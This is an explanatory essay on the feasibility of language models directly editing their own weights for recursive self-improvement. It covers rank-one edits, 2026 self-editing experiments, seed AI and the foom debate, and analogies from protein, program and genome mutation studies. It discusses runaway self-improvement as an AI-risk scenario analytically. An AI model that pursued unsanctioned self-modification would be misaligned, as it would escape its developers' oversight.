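# How Feasible Is Deliberate Self-Modification of a Neural Network's Weights?

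## What it would mean for a network to edit its own weights

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Engineers normally set the weights by training, in which a fixed mathematical procedure called an optimiser changes all or many of them in small steps until the network makes fewer errors on a body of data. In deliberate self-modification, a network that already had some level of skill would inspect its own weights, choose which to change, and write in new values without a training run. If each change improved the network and the improved network made the next change, the process would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

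People argued about self-improving machines long before anyone could try the idea on a language model's weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) were the first published attempts, both in November 2026. In each, a model raised its own score on mathematics problems. The long-standing worry is that networks are fragile. Their weights depend on one another in ways nobody fully understands, so an edit that fixes one thing could easily break several others.

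### Weights, hidden states and a small edit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. The 27-billion-weight model that Fan and colleagues used has 64 of them. Each layer reads the hidden state, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer the network turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Running the network in this way, from input to output, is a forward pass. (In the self-editing experiments one counted "pass" is a whole batch of such runs.)

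A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. The MLP block multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, a table of weights, to get a longer list of intermediate numbers, then applies a simple nonlinear function that shrinks many of them towards zero. It multiplies the results by a second matrix, called the output matrix, to get what it adds to the hidden state. The attention block also ends in an output matrix. Since a layer affects the hidden state only through these two output matrices, they are a natural place to intervene.

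Suppose an output matrix W had just four weights, and an editor replaced it with W′:

```
W  =  1   2          W′  =  0.1   1.4
      3   1                 1.8   0.2
```

Given the intermediate numbers (1, 1), W produces (3, 4). The editor picked a direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), and halved the matrix's output along it. The formula is W′ = W − αuuᵀW, with α = 0.5. The term uᵀW is (3, 2) and measures how strongly each intermediate number affects the output along u. Multiplying it by u and by one half gives the amounts to subtract from W, which are (0.9, 0.6) for the top row and (1.2, 0.8) for the bottom.

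With the same input, W′ produces (1.5, 2), half of the old output, because (3, 4) lies along u. For the input (2, −3), W gives (−4, 3), which is at right angles to u, and W′ gives the same output. All four weights have changed, but the only effect is to halve the part of the output that lies along u.

This is a rank-one edit. Both rows of the change are multiples of a single pattern, (3, 2), so one output direction and one input pattern describe the whole change. A matrix of realistic size, with 5,000 rows and 15,000 columns, holds 75 million weights, but 20,000 numbers are enough to specify a rank-one change to it. Fan and colleagues gave their model this formula as a ready-made function, and Zhang and Li's toolkit also includes it.

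The arithmetic gives the exact change in the matrix's output, but not the effect on the rest of the network. Every later layer transforms the altered hidden state nonlinearly, and the direction that the editor weakened may also matter for tasks the editor never considered. Changes in behaviour beyond the intended target are called ripple effects. Some are welcome, as when correcting a fact also corrects what follows from it, and others are harmful.

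For comparison, suppose we train the same small matrix, W, for one step, and the correct output for (1, 1) is (3, 3). W's output is (3, 4), which is off by (0, 1). The gradient is a table with the same shape as W that gives, for each weight, how fast the error grows as that weight increases. If we measure the error as half the squared difference, the gradient's rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the gradient from W, which changes the bottom row to (2.9, 0.9) and the output to (3, 3.8), a little closer to the target.

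A training step on a single token and a direct edit can both be rank-one changes with exactly the same form, but they differ in where the direction of the change comes from. Training finds it by tracing an error back through all the later layers to each weight, and repeats this over many examples and steps. A direct editor has to find its direction some other way, for instance by reading the weights, comparing hidden states, or guessing and testing.

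### Other things a system can change

Most work on self-improvement has made AI systems better without anyone choosing values for their weights. Zhang and Li distinguish three existing routes, in which models generate and judge their own training data, choose training recipes, or rewrite the scaffold (the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory). An earlier system called SEAL comes close to self-editing. In SEAL, a model writes its own training texts and picks the training settings, but the optimiser still determines how each weight changes during ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Darwin Gödel Machine is further from self-editing, because it rewrites the code of a software agent while the language model inside it stays frozen.

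Editing a weight is attractive because the change persists, so the work is done only once. Fan and colleagues point out that a prompt is gone once the task changes, and that extra reasoning at answer time takes more computation for every answer.

Hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, are a borderline case. *AI self-improvement is possible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, classes them as direct modification of weights, one of five ways it lists in which one system could manage a network. The second network needs no training run, but somebody must first train the hypernetwork, and according to the essay, researchers have had difficulty getting hypernetworks to work well. Weight-space programming is a narrower activity, in which a general-purpose language model reads and writes a network's weights, guided by a description in ordinary language. Normally,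 an optimiser sets the weights after an engineer has chosen the design, the data and the measure of error. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory introduced the term on 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applied the method to steering a real tractor.

Self-editing is the special case where a model edits its own weights or those of an identical copy. In practice, the model edits a copy. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the editor keeps running on unchanged weights while its edits apply to test runs, so a bad edit cannot disable the editor halfway through the job. Recursion also requires the edited model to take over as the editor, as Zhang and Li arranged.

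### Seed AI

The older picture of self-improvement was about code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, coined the term "seed AI" for a general AI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help, as LessWrong's *Seed AI* records. It might start out with very little intelligence and reach the human level, or pass it, over many rounds. The corresponding entry on the Alignment Forum adds a condition: the system has to keep its original goals through all this rewriting. (A Gödel machine, a theoretical design that accepts a rewrite only after proving it useful, is the strict version.)

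This was a sensible guess in 2003, Soares and Bensinger argue in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 defence of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, did not work at the time, and few other methods did. It seemed that progress would require someone to understand intelligence, and that this person could then build "a simple, small, clean AI" and leave the rest of the improvement to the machine.

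Yudkowsky expected the rest to go fast. If a system improves at a constant rate m, its ability rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the rate is proportional to its current ability, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Yudkowsky's view that the process "should either flatline or blow up", since only a very particular law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the argument they had on a blog in late 2008 ("foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in capability).

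Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools, and his team's 1968 demonstration included hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s most of the funding was gone, and the tools had apparently not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually accumulate across a large community. I think the same concern applies to weights, since a network could edit its own weights and still improve very little with each edit.

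The early writers were doubtful about neural networks. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, architectures not designed for self-improvement, such as neural networks, "would have a harder time self-improving". An early version of LessWrong's entry put evolutionary algorithms in the same group. Neither entry gives much reason for this beyond the fact that nobody built such systems to modify themselves.

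Soares and Bensinger do not think that deep learning undermined the argument, whose main conclusion, they say, was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly surpass humans, whatever the route. They grant that the first general AI might have a mind so messy that it could do drastic things in the world before it could understand itself. One reader objected that this account played down the history, because the institute, under its earlier name, had intended to build a seed AI. The objection has some bearing on weight editing. The argument depends little on whether neural networks fit the idea of seed AI if that idea was only an illustration. But if seed AI was the expected mechanism, deep learning removed it, and direct weight edits are the nearest thing to a replacement.

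### The argument over deep learning

An April 2023 exchange on LessWrong opened with the claim that recursive self-improvement of the seed-AI sort is largely irrelevant to deep learning. A search-like process selects a large model's weights, and no one designs them. Unlike good software, they are not divided into modules with known purposes. Self-improvement would therefore mean training successors, each at great expense.

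One participant attributed the difficulty to the fact that networks don't separate code from data. A programmer can speed up a sorting routine without knowing what it will sort. In a network, the same weights hold both procedures and facts, so an editor cannot reason about one while ignoring the other. Another participant rejected the comparison because weights are more like compiled code, the machine-readable output that programmers rarely edit. On this view, the source code of a deep-learning system is the code for its architecture, data collection, training and use, all of which an AI could improve. This is a fair defence of recursive self-improvement in general, but it doesn't make editing weights directly any more feasible.

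An optimist in the exchange suggested that AI systems could become very good at predicting the effects of weight edits, as they had at predicting how proteins fold, and could then build new reasoning circuits directly. A sceptic replied that getting the information in a gradient update requires running that computation or an equivalent one, along with feedback on particular inputs. The optimist's side answered that predicting how a protein folds without simulating the physics would once have sounded just as fanciful, and that people were already editing networks by hand.

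The sceptic seems right that some signal about errors has to come from somewhere. But graded answers from forward passes also carry such a signal, and the gradient's advantage is mainly efficiency. One backward calculation takes about as much compute as a few forward passes and yields a slope for every weight at once. Measuring those slopes by nudging one weight at a time would take billions of runs. An editor without gradients therefore needs some reason to look in only a few places, such as a difference between the hidden states of successful and failed answers. Fan and colleagues let their model collect this kind of evidence, within a limit of 20 counted passes. Their experiment tests whether reasoning can replace the gradient in choosing a direction, not whether an error signal is needed.

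The comparison with proteins is weaker than it first looks. The programs that predict folding learned from a large database of solved structures, and the same physics governs every protein. An editor would need a comparable stock of edits with known outcomes, each of which would have to be tested, and regularities found in one network may not hold in another. *AI self-improvement is possible* raises the related difficulty that changing a network's weights in effect changes the problem domain, so a system specialised in managing the modifications becomes less suited to the job as they accumulate. This presumably matters less when the edits are small, since an editor should still be mostly suited to a network that has changed by a fraction of a percent.

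The work cited as an example of editing by hand steered a maze-solving network by adding a vector to its internal activations while it ran, which doesn't change the weights. The difference from editing weights is small, though, because adding the same vector to a language model's hidden state on every run has the same effect as adding a bias term, and a bias is a weight.

One participant also objected that even if a system could predict the effects of its edits, giving the model good tools and fine-tuning it would probably take less computation. This draws on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods that use more computation have tended to beat methods that rely on built-in human insight. This objection is the harder one to answer, because an edit may work and still be a poor use of computation. It can be tested by experiment, however. *Weight-Space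 Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested editors against prompting and gradient-based training, giving each editor sixteen worked examples and at most fifty runs of the model.

### Would understanding make it easy?

Max Daniel has argued that code looks easy to modify because current programs are simple compared with human thought. This challenges an intuition behind much of this discussion, that an AI should find self-improvement easier than people do because software is easier to change than brains. Physically, rearranging the contents of a memory chip is not obviously easier than rearranging matter in a brain. Programmers manage it because they have built layers of abstraction, from assembly language to modern programming languages, and they could build those layers because the programs were simple enough for them to understand.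 Such layers might not be possible for a program as complex as the system editing it.

Daniel's critics answered that digital systems also differ from brains in that they can be copied. Copying lets an editor, unlike a brain surgeon, try many small changes in parallel, compare each with the original, and discard the failures, though it doesn't make the network easier to understand.

Automated interpretability might supply the missing abstractions. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes and how. If AI systems could do this work themselves, they could find the clumsy procedures that training had produced and replace them with better ones. One defender of the idea compared training to evolution, which never gave any animal steel bones because no series of small, useful steps leads to them, whereas an engineer can choose to use steel. Arithmetic is the obvious candidate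 for replacement, since a few lines of code do it better than anything a network learns. Critics reply that arithmetic is a special case. They argue that perception, planning and writing poems may have no compact algorithm, and that a network that replaces learned parts with fixed code may run faster but lose the ability to keep learning.

Current models can read some things from weights, but a recent test of how they do it was discouraging. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) had a model examine weights without running any code or the network itself. The paper concluded that the model did local arithmetic and filled in the rest from prior expectations, and did not trace how the weights work together. The test was deliberately restrictive, whereas in practice an editor can run the network and check.

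### "Unlikely" and "merely hard"

Some of the disagreement comes from vague terms, including "unlikely" and "merely hard." Here, recursive self-improvement by direct weight edits is *unlikely* if even edits that pass careful tests improve the network too little for the gains to compound, or if training always does better with the same data and computation. It is *merely hard* if useful edits take a lot of work to find now but will take less as models and tools improve.

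Repeated self-edits can each improve a network without compounding if the gains shrink quickly enough. Suppose the first successful edit adds two points to a model's accuracy and each later edit adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can never exceed four points. If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the previous one, with r below 1, the limit is g/(1 − r). A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, might behave this way when applied to its own code, becoming perhaps 20% faster after the first round, another 3% faster after the second, and soon no faster at all. Several rounds of improvement are therefore weak evidence of compounding unless later gains are about as large as earlier ones. The gains also have to appear on held-out problems, which played no part in making or choosing the edit.

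Accuracy also doesn't directly measure whether an edit makes the model better at editing, which is necessary for each round of edits to improve the next. A model that solves more mathematics problems may be no better at finding its next edit. A direct test would give the original and edited models the same editing task and budget, then compare the edits they find.

The condition about training is strict, since one well-run counterexample would disprove "always", but a counterexample on a narrow task would not change much. An important counterexample would be a class of improvements that direct edits can achieve with fewer resources than training, or that training cannot achieve with the available data.

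The compute needed to find a useful edit could fall in two ways. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit which raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Search takes less compute when forward passes do. Better models and interpretability tools make understanding easier, and that understanding could cut the number of tests by a far larger factor. But the easy edits will probably be found first, making each new one harder to find than the last by either method.

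Fragility adds to the resources that editing requires. An editor that can copy the network and discard failures can succeed even if most changes are unsafe, as long as good ones are common enough among those it might plausibly try that it finds one before its resources run out.

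## Mutation and redesign in proteins, programs and genomes

For nearly a century, biologists have studied how common useful changes are in living things. They have altered proteins and whole genomes, at random and by design, and counted how many still worked. Computer scientists have done the same with programs. These systems, like neural networks, consist of parts that depend on one another. Researchers have tested every possible variant of a few small pieces of them, which nobody could do for a network.

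### Fitness landscapes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright compared evolution to movement across a landscape. Each point is a possible genotype, an organism's full set of genes, and similar genotypes lie close together. The height at each point is the genotype's fitness, roughly how well an organism with it survives and reproduces. Mutations move a population across the landscape in small steps, and natural selection keeps the steps that lead uphill. In a passage that *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes, Wright worried that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak and leave it there. Countless higher peaks might exist elsewhere, but the species would have to go downhill first to reach them.

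The same picture applies to anything with many possible designs and a way to score them. For a network, a point is one setting of all the weights, and the height could be accuracy on a test. An editor that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements faces Wright's problem of getting stuck on a low peak. It can cross a valley by making several changes at once, if it has some information about where higher ground is.

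Valleys come from epistasis, which *Empirical fitness landscapes and the predictability of evolution* (de Visser and Krug, 2014) defines as any genetic interaction that makes a mutation's effect depend on the genetic background. Without epistasis, each change would have a fixed value, so an editor could find the single best design by testing every change separately and keeping all the good ones. Separate peaks require a strong form of epistasis, in which two changes are each harmful alone but helpful together. A better lock and its key are like this, because neither works with the old version of the other.

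Some mutations are neutral, meaning they leave function unchanged. Designs connected by neutral mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without losing fitness and end up next to improvements that were many steps away when it started. So a change with no measurable effect can still alter the effect of the next change.

### How interdependence multiplies peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how the number of peaks grows as the parts of a design become more interdependent. A design is a string of N parts, each in one of two states. For each part, the model draws a random contribution to fitness for every combination of the part's own state and the states of K other parts. A design's fitness is the sum of its parts' contributions.

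If K is 0, each part has one best state regardless of the others, and the landscape has a single peak. If K is N − 1, every part depends on every other, so changing any one part redraws all the contributions, and a design's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness.

A design has N neighbours, one for each part that could change, and it is a peak if it is fitter than all of them. In this fully interdependent case, the fitness values of the design and its neighbours are N + 1 independent random draws. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a given design is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for N = 10 and almost 50,000 for N = 20.

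Networks are far from this extreme. Their outputs change continuously with the weights, so similar weights give similar outputs. The formula is useful as a worst case, in which trying one change at a time is nearly hopeless and knowing one design doesn't help with the next.

### Small steps in many dimensions

The statistician Ronald Fisher had proposed a smoother model in 1930. In his model, an organism is a point in a space of n traits, and the ideal organism is another point at distance d. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the ideal.

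Let c be the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the ideal, so that c is 1 for a step straight towards it and 0 for a step at right angles. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is d² − 2drc + r². This is smaller than d² only if c is greater than r/(2d). In a space with many dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one that matters. The values of c follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that a random step helps is therefore about

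```
1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)
```

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With 100 traits and d = 1, a random step of size 0.02 has a 46% chance of helping. A step of 0.2 has a 16% chance, and a step of 0.6 has about one chance in 700. The number of traits matters as much as step size. With 10,000 traits, a random step of 0.2 almost never helps.

Tiny random changes achieve very little, however. If the organism is at distance d from the ideal, and c is the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of the ideal, the best step has length cd and leaves the organism at distance d√(1 − c²). In 100 dimensions a fairly lucky random direction has c = 0.1, and even a step of the best length closes only 0.5% of the gap. An editor with partial knowledge who picks a direction 60 degrees off the right one has c = 0.5 and can close 13% of the gap in one step, whether there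 are 100 dimensions or a billion. So in Fisher's model, understanding a system helps more the larger the system is. The gradient also provides knowledge about direction, and in this model it points straight at the ideal.

The model has one smooth peak and treats all traits as equally important. A network has billions of weights, but many changes to them barely affect a given task, so the effective n is smaller than the number of weights by an unknown factor.

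### What experiments on proteins found

The green fluorescent protein of the jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* is easy to test because anyone can see whether it glows. In *Local fitness landscape of the green fluorescent protein*, Sarkisyan, Bolotin and colleagues (2016) introduced random mutations into its gene, an average of 3.7 per copy. They sorted cells carrying the mutant genes by brightness and sequenced the genes to measure the brightness of 51,715 versions of the protein.

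At least three quarters of single mutations made the protein dimmer, many only slightly, and 9.4% cut brightness more than fivefold. About half of the versions with four mutations did not glow at all. If only the severe mutations mattered, about a third of these versions would contain one and be dim.

The likely reason is that each slightly harmful mutation makes the folded protein a little less stable, which the protein tolerates up to a point before it fails to hold its shape. The data fit this explanation well. A model that only added up the effects of single mutations, on a logarithmic scale, explained 70% of the variation in brightness. When Sarkisyan and colleagues passed that sum through an S-shaped threshold curve, the model explained 85%, and a more flexible curve raised this to almost 94%. Most of the epistasis came from the mutations' combined effect on stability, and comparatively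 little from clashes between particular pairs.

When a series of edits draws on a shared reserve, the edits can each pass a test individually but fail together, and the editor gets little warning from the score as the reserve runs down. But if that one hidden quantity explains most of the failures, an editor who can measure it can tell when failure is near.

Even closely related proteins can differ greatly in how many mutations they tolerate. Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, repeated the experiment on three more fluorescent proteins. The number of mutations at which half of the variants stopped working ranged from 3.2 to 6.2. It was 4.1 for the jellyfish protein from the original experiment and 5.8 for a protein from the same genus, which shared 82% of its amino acids and showed almost no epistasis.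 If networks are similar, the amount of editing one model tolerates may be a poor guide to how much another model with nearly the same design tolerates.

Experiments of this kind test most of the variants close to a working protein but very few of the more distant ones. Sarkisyan and colleagues tested 90% of the single mutants that changing one DNA letter could produce, but only about three in ten billion of the possible variants with five mutations. Finding out whether evolution gets stuck on low peaks requires a complete landscape, in which every variant has been measured.

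*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) reports how changes to nine DNA letters in one gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* affect its fitness. The gene codes for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme the bacterium needs to live. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this enzyme, and mutations in those nine letters can make the bacterium resistant. Each letter has four options, which gives 262,144 variants. The team edited nearly all of them into living bacteria, grew the bacteria in a low dose of trimethoprim, and measured the fitness of 99.7% of the variants from how their numbers changed.

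In about 93% of the variants, the enzyme did not work. The landscape had 514 peaks, roughly as many as a fully random NK landscape would have, and 408 of them were lower than the natural version of the gene. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations, each climbing from a random starting point. Although Wright's concern seems to apply in full to this landscape, 76.5% of the populations reached one of the high peaks, in fewer than six steps on average.

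They got there because uphill routes to the high peaks were plentiful. Of the shortest routes to a high peak, 86% climbed all the way from two steps away, 21% from five steps and only 1% from nine. But nine changes can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% still leaves thousands of routes. On average, a variant had 1,200 shortest uphill routes to high peaks and about two to low ones. Chemistry also helped, because nearly all the working variants have one of two similar amino acids in the middle of the three positions that the nine letters encode, and 78% of the successful climbs began by acquiring one of them.

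Papkou and colleagues left out the broken variants that had no working neighbour, nearly half of the total, so every climb started at most one mutation away from a working enzyme. An editor who starts with a trained network is in a similar position. The landscape also covers only three amino acids of one protein. Still, the result shows that counting peaks is a poor way to judge whether stepwise improvement is possible.

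The simulated populations often ended on different peaks with similar fitness, but such peaks can differ in other ways. Some of the high peaks carry mutations that also protect against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, while one has a mutation that doesn't. The original experiment could not have revealed this difference because it used only the unmodified drug. Similarly, two edits that give a network the same score on a mathematics test may have different effects on abilities the test doesn't measure.

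Optimists about weight edits hope that prediction can replace climbing. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, compared the performance of dozens of machine-learning models with the shapes of the protein and RNA landscapes they had to predict. The model with the best average score on 217 protein tasks came first in only 14 of them. The models did worse on landscapes with more peaks, more epistasis and more neutral ground. By contrast, when Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues used machine learning to design new fluorescent proteins, predictions were more accurate for the fragile proteins than for the robust ones. This may be because a protein that tolerates almost every mutation gives a model few failures to learn from.

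### Random edits to computer programs

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random changes to 22 programs, from short sorting routines to web servers and file compressors. They copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements, or single instructions in the compiled code, making one change per copy of the program. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all of their tests, and the figure was at least 21.2% for every program. Programmers tend to think of software as more brittle than this, since one wrong character can stop a program from running.

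Weak tests can make harmful changes look harmless, so Schulte and colleagues took several precautions. They changed only code that the tests ran, and they counted variants that compiled to the same instructions only once. They also included programs with very thorough tests, among them four sorting routines whose tests exercised every instruction, and between a fifth and a third of the changes to these were still harmless. For one of the routines, they checked 35 harmless variants by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Some did redundant work, and others printed different spacing or changed a variable that no longer mattered.

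Weak tests do make programs look more robust, though. When sorting programs only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of variants passed. A robustness figure therefore depends on the system, the kind of change and the test. The 36.8% for programs can't be compared directly with the 7% of bacterial enzyme variants that worked, because the enzyme variants mostly contained several mutations at positions that evolution has kept nearly constant.

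Harmless changes can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and kept adding random changes, discarding any that made the program fail its tests. After 250 rounds, the working programs were 250 changes away from the original. The later versions were more tolerant of further changes, partly because they had gained useless instructions, but tolerance also rose when the team kept the programs from growing.

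Some of the changes were useful. The team planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 variants of each that passed the ordinary tests, and then ran the variants on a further test that exposed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant passed this test. Random editing had therefore improved these programs without targeting the bugs, but it took thousands of attempts per program, and the extra test was needed to identify the repaired variants.

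### Random loss and targeted loss

A few changes can be far worse than the average random change. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied networks in the general sense of points joined by links, such as the internet. In many of these, most points have few links and a handful of hubs have very many. The researchers simulated deleting points from such a network and measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two remaining points. Removing 5% of the points at random left this average almost unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it.

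Cells show a similar pattern. Jeong and colleagues (2001), in *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, looked at which proteins in yeast bind to each other. About 21% of proteins with five or fewer known partners were essential, meaning yeast could not live without them, compared with about 62% of the few proteins with more than 15 partners.

Language models also tolerate many random changes to their weights but depend heavily on a few of those weights. An editor that looks for influential weights, because changing them has a visible effect, is therefore working where mistakes do the most damage. But an edit can only improve the model if it changes something that influences the model's behavior.

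Yeast is the best-studied case of removing parts one at a time. An international consortium deleted nearly every gene individually, and *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever et al., 2002) reported that only about 19% were essential for growth in a rich medium. *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast* (Hillenmeyer et al., 2008) tested the deletion strains under hundreds of kinds of stress and found that 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one condition. Most of the genes that were not essential in the rich medium were therefore needed for normal growth under other conditions.

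Redundancy is another reason single-gene deletions give misleading results. If two genes can do the same essential job, deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both kills the cell. Geneticists call these genes a synthetic lethal pair, and such pairs caused much of the trouble in one of the most ambitious attempts to redesign a cell.

### Building a minimal cell

That attempt is also the closest biological match to deliberate weight editing, because the engineers chose every change in advance, wrote the new genome and tested it. *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, by Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016), describes a bacterium reduced to little more than the genes it needs to grow in the laboratory. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where most of them worked, had already made a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with only 901 genes.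 They planned to work out which genes were unnecessary, design a genome without them, build it from chemicals and put it into a cell.

The first design drew on the published literature and on some data from transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random and disrupt any gene they land in. If a cell survived with a transposon in a gene, the team considered that gene dispensable. On this basis they removed 440 genes. They built the design in eight segments and tested each one in an otherwise complete genome. Only one segment produced living cells, and they grew poorly.

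The team had collected the transposon data too soon after the insertions, when cells with a damaged but useful gene were still alive and dividing slowly. So the team made a larger set of insertions and let the cells grow for more than 40 generations, which gave slow growers time to disappear. This revealed a third kind of gene, which the team called quasi-essential. A cell can live without any one of these genes but grows less well. Of the 901 genes, 240 were essential, 229 were quasi-essential and 432 seemed unnecessary.

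A new design kept the quasi-essential genes. This time all eight segments worked when the team tested them separately, but a genome combining all eight did not produce a living cell. The team suspected synthetic lethal pairs, where one segment lacked one gene of a pair and another segment lacked its partner. Testing the segments separately would have missed this, because the other seven-eighths of the genome still contained a gene that could substitute for the missing one.

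Nobody could list the pairs in advance, so the team mixed new and original segments until they found combinations that produced living cells. One combination had four new segments and four original ones. When they repeated the transposon experiment in this half-reduced cell, some genes that had been unnecessary in the full genome were now essential or quasi-essential. This experiment and individual deletions identified 26 genes as candidates to put back. After further repairs, the team had a living cell. Another round of insertions and deletions led to the final version, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes.

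One segment went wrong for a different reason. Cells with that segment grew very slowly for six days, and then faster-growing patches appeared in the colony. The team sequenced the fast growers and found new mutations near an essential gene. In deleting a neighbouring gene, the designers had accidentally removed the stretch of DNA that switches the essential gene on, and the random mutations compensated for the mistake. This is a ripple effect in the sense of the previous section, because the deletion worked as intended but also silenced a nearby gene.

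The finished cell divided about every three hours, compared with one hour for the original. The designers could not assign a specific biological function to 149 of its genes, almost a third. For 79 of these, they could not name even a broad functional category, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*. Ten years later, the share of genes with unknown functions had fallen to about 15%, according to Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, who proposed functions for a quarter of those genes.

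Deliberate redesign therefore succeeded without full understanding. The team only needed to know what happened when a gene was missing, not what the gene was for. But they had to find this out again after each major change, because the effect of losing a gene depended on which other genes were present. Similarly, if a network edited itself repeatedly, a map of its important weights would go out of date as the edits accumulated. How fast this happens probably depends on the size of the edits, and the Venter team's were very large, removing about half of the genome.

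Evolution later repaired much of the damage. Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of a minimal cell*, found that removing genes had reduced the cell's fitness by more than half, and that the cell regained the lost fitness over 2,000 generations of ordinary mutation and selection. Results in *E. coli* are similar. *Bacterial genome reductions* reports that a strain missing 29.7% of its genome took almost twice as long to divide, and *Experimental Challenges for Reduced Genomes* describes other reduced strains that recovered their growth after 400 to 800 generations. A rough design followed by a long period of small, tested changes worked better than design alone. The corresponding procedure for a network would be a direct edit followed by some training.

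### Rewriting a genome without changing its proteins

Recoding experiments make far more changes than the minimal cell required, and most of the changes do no harm. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter units called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several synonymous codons, and replacing one with another leaves the protein the same. If engineers replace every instance of a codon in a genome, they can give that codon a new use, such as adding an artificial amino acid to proteins.

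In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, Jason Chin's group in Cambridge (Fredens et al., 2019) replaced 18,214 codons in *E. coli* so that its genome no longer used three of the 64 possible codons. Their replacement rules needed corrections at only seven positions. The group had earlier tried several sets of rules on a short stretch of the genome, and some had failed. The recoded bacteria grew about 1.6 times more slowly than their parent strain.

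Two teams went further in 2025. Grome and colleagues, in *Engineering a genomically recoded organism with one stop codon*, started with a strain that already lacked one of the codons that mark the end of a protein, and replaced 1,195 copies of another. Robertson and colleagues, from Chin's group, in *Escherichia coli with a 57-codon genetic code*, made more than 101,000 changes to remove seven codons from use. The second team's bacteria lived, but took roughly four times as long to divide as ordinary *E. coli*.

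The number of changes to a genome is a poor measure of risk, because a cell can survive 18,000 changes and grow moderately slower, while one misplaced deletion can nearly stop its growth. Recoding works because its designers know a rule for which changes should preserve function, and it slows growth somewhat because the rule is only approximately true. Papkou and colleagues note that synonymous codons can affect how stable a gene's RNA copy is, and how fast and accurately the cell turns it into protein.

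Networks have exact rules of this kind. For example, an editor can reorder the intermediate numbers in the MLP block, as long as it rearranges both matrices to match. Almost every weight in the block may then have a new value, but the network computes exactly the same function. This kind of edit improves nothing, but it proves that even a huge change to the weights need not damage a network if the individual changes fit together.

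### How far the comparison carries over to networks

Like a cell, a trained network is the product of a long, blind process of improvement that left no documentation. Both have redundant parts, which can hide the importance of any one of them, and edits that are safe separately may be unsafe together. These similarities suggest that editing from knowledge alone will often fail and that each edit needs testing in the network where it will be used.

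Weights are harder to work with than genes in one respect. A gene has a beginning and an end, and it usually has related genes in other species whose functions biologists have studied. The Venter team used such comparisons to assign a function to about half of their cell's genes with near certainty. A single weight can't be identified this way, because the order of the intermediate numbers is arbitrary and the weight in the same position in another network generally does something unrelated.

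Other differences make a network easier to modify. Engineers either delete a gene or leave it in place, whereas an editor can change a weight by any amount. Making edits smaller weakens epistasis, the interaction between them. Halving two small edits roughly halves the effect of each but cuts the effect of their interaction to about a quarter, so interactions hardly matter when edits are small enough. Harmful edits are also informative, because reversing the sign of a small one normally gives a helpful edit, provided the score varies smoothly with the weights.

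But small edits have small effects, which are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a model solves half of its test problems and an edit raises its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting that improvement with reasonable confidence would take about two million problems per version of the model, or fewer if both versions answer the same problems. Much larger edits are easier to evaluate, but they reintroduce the interactions.

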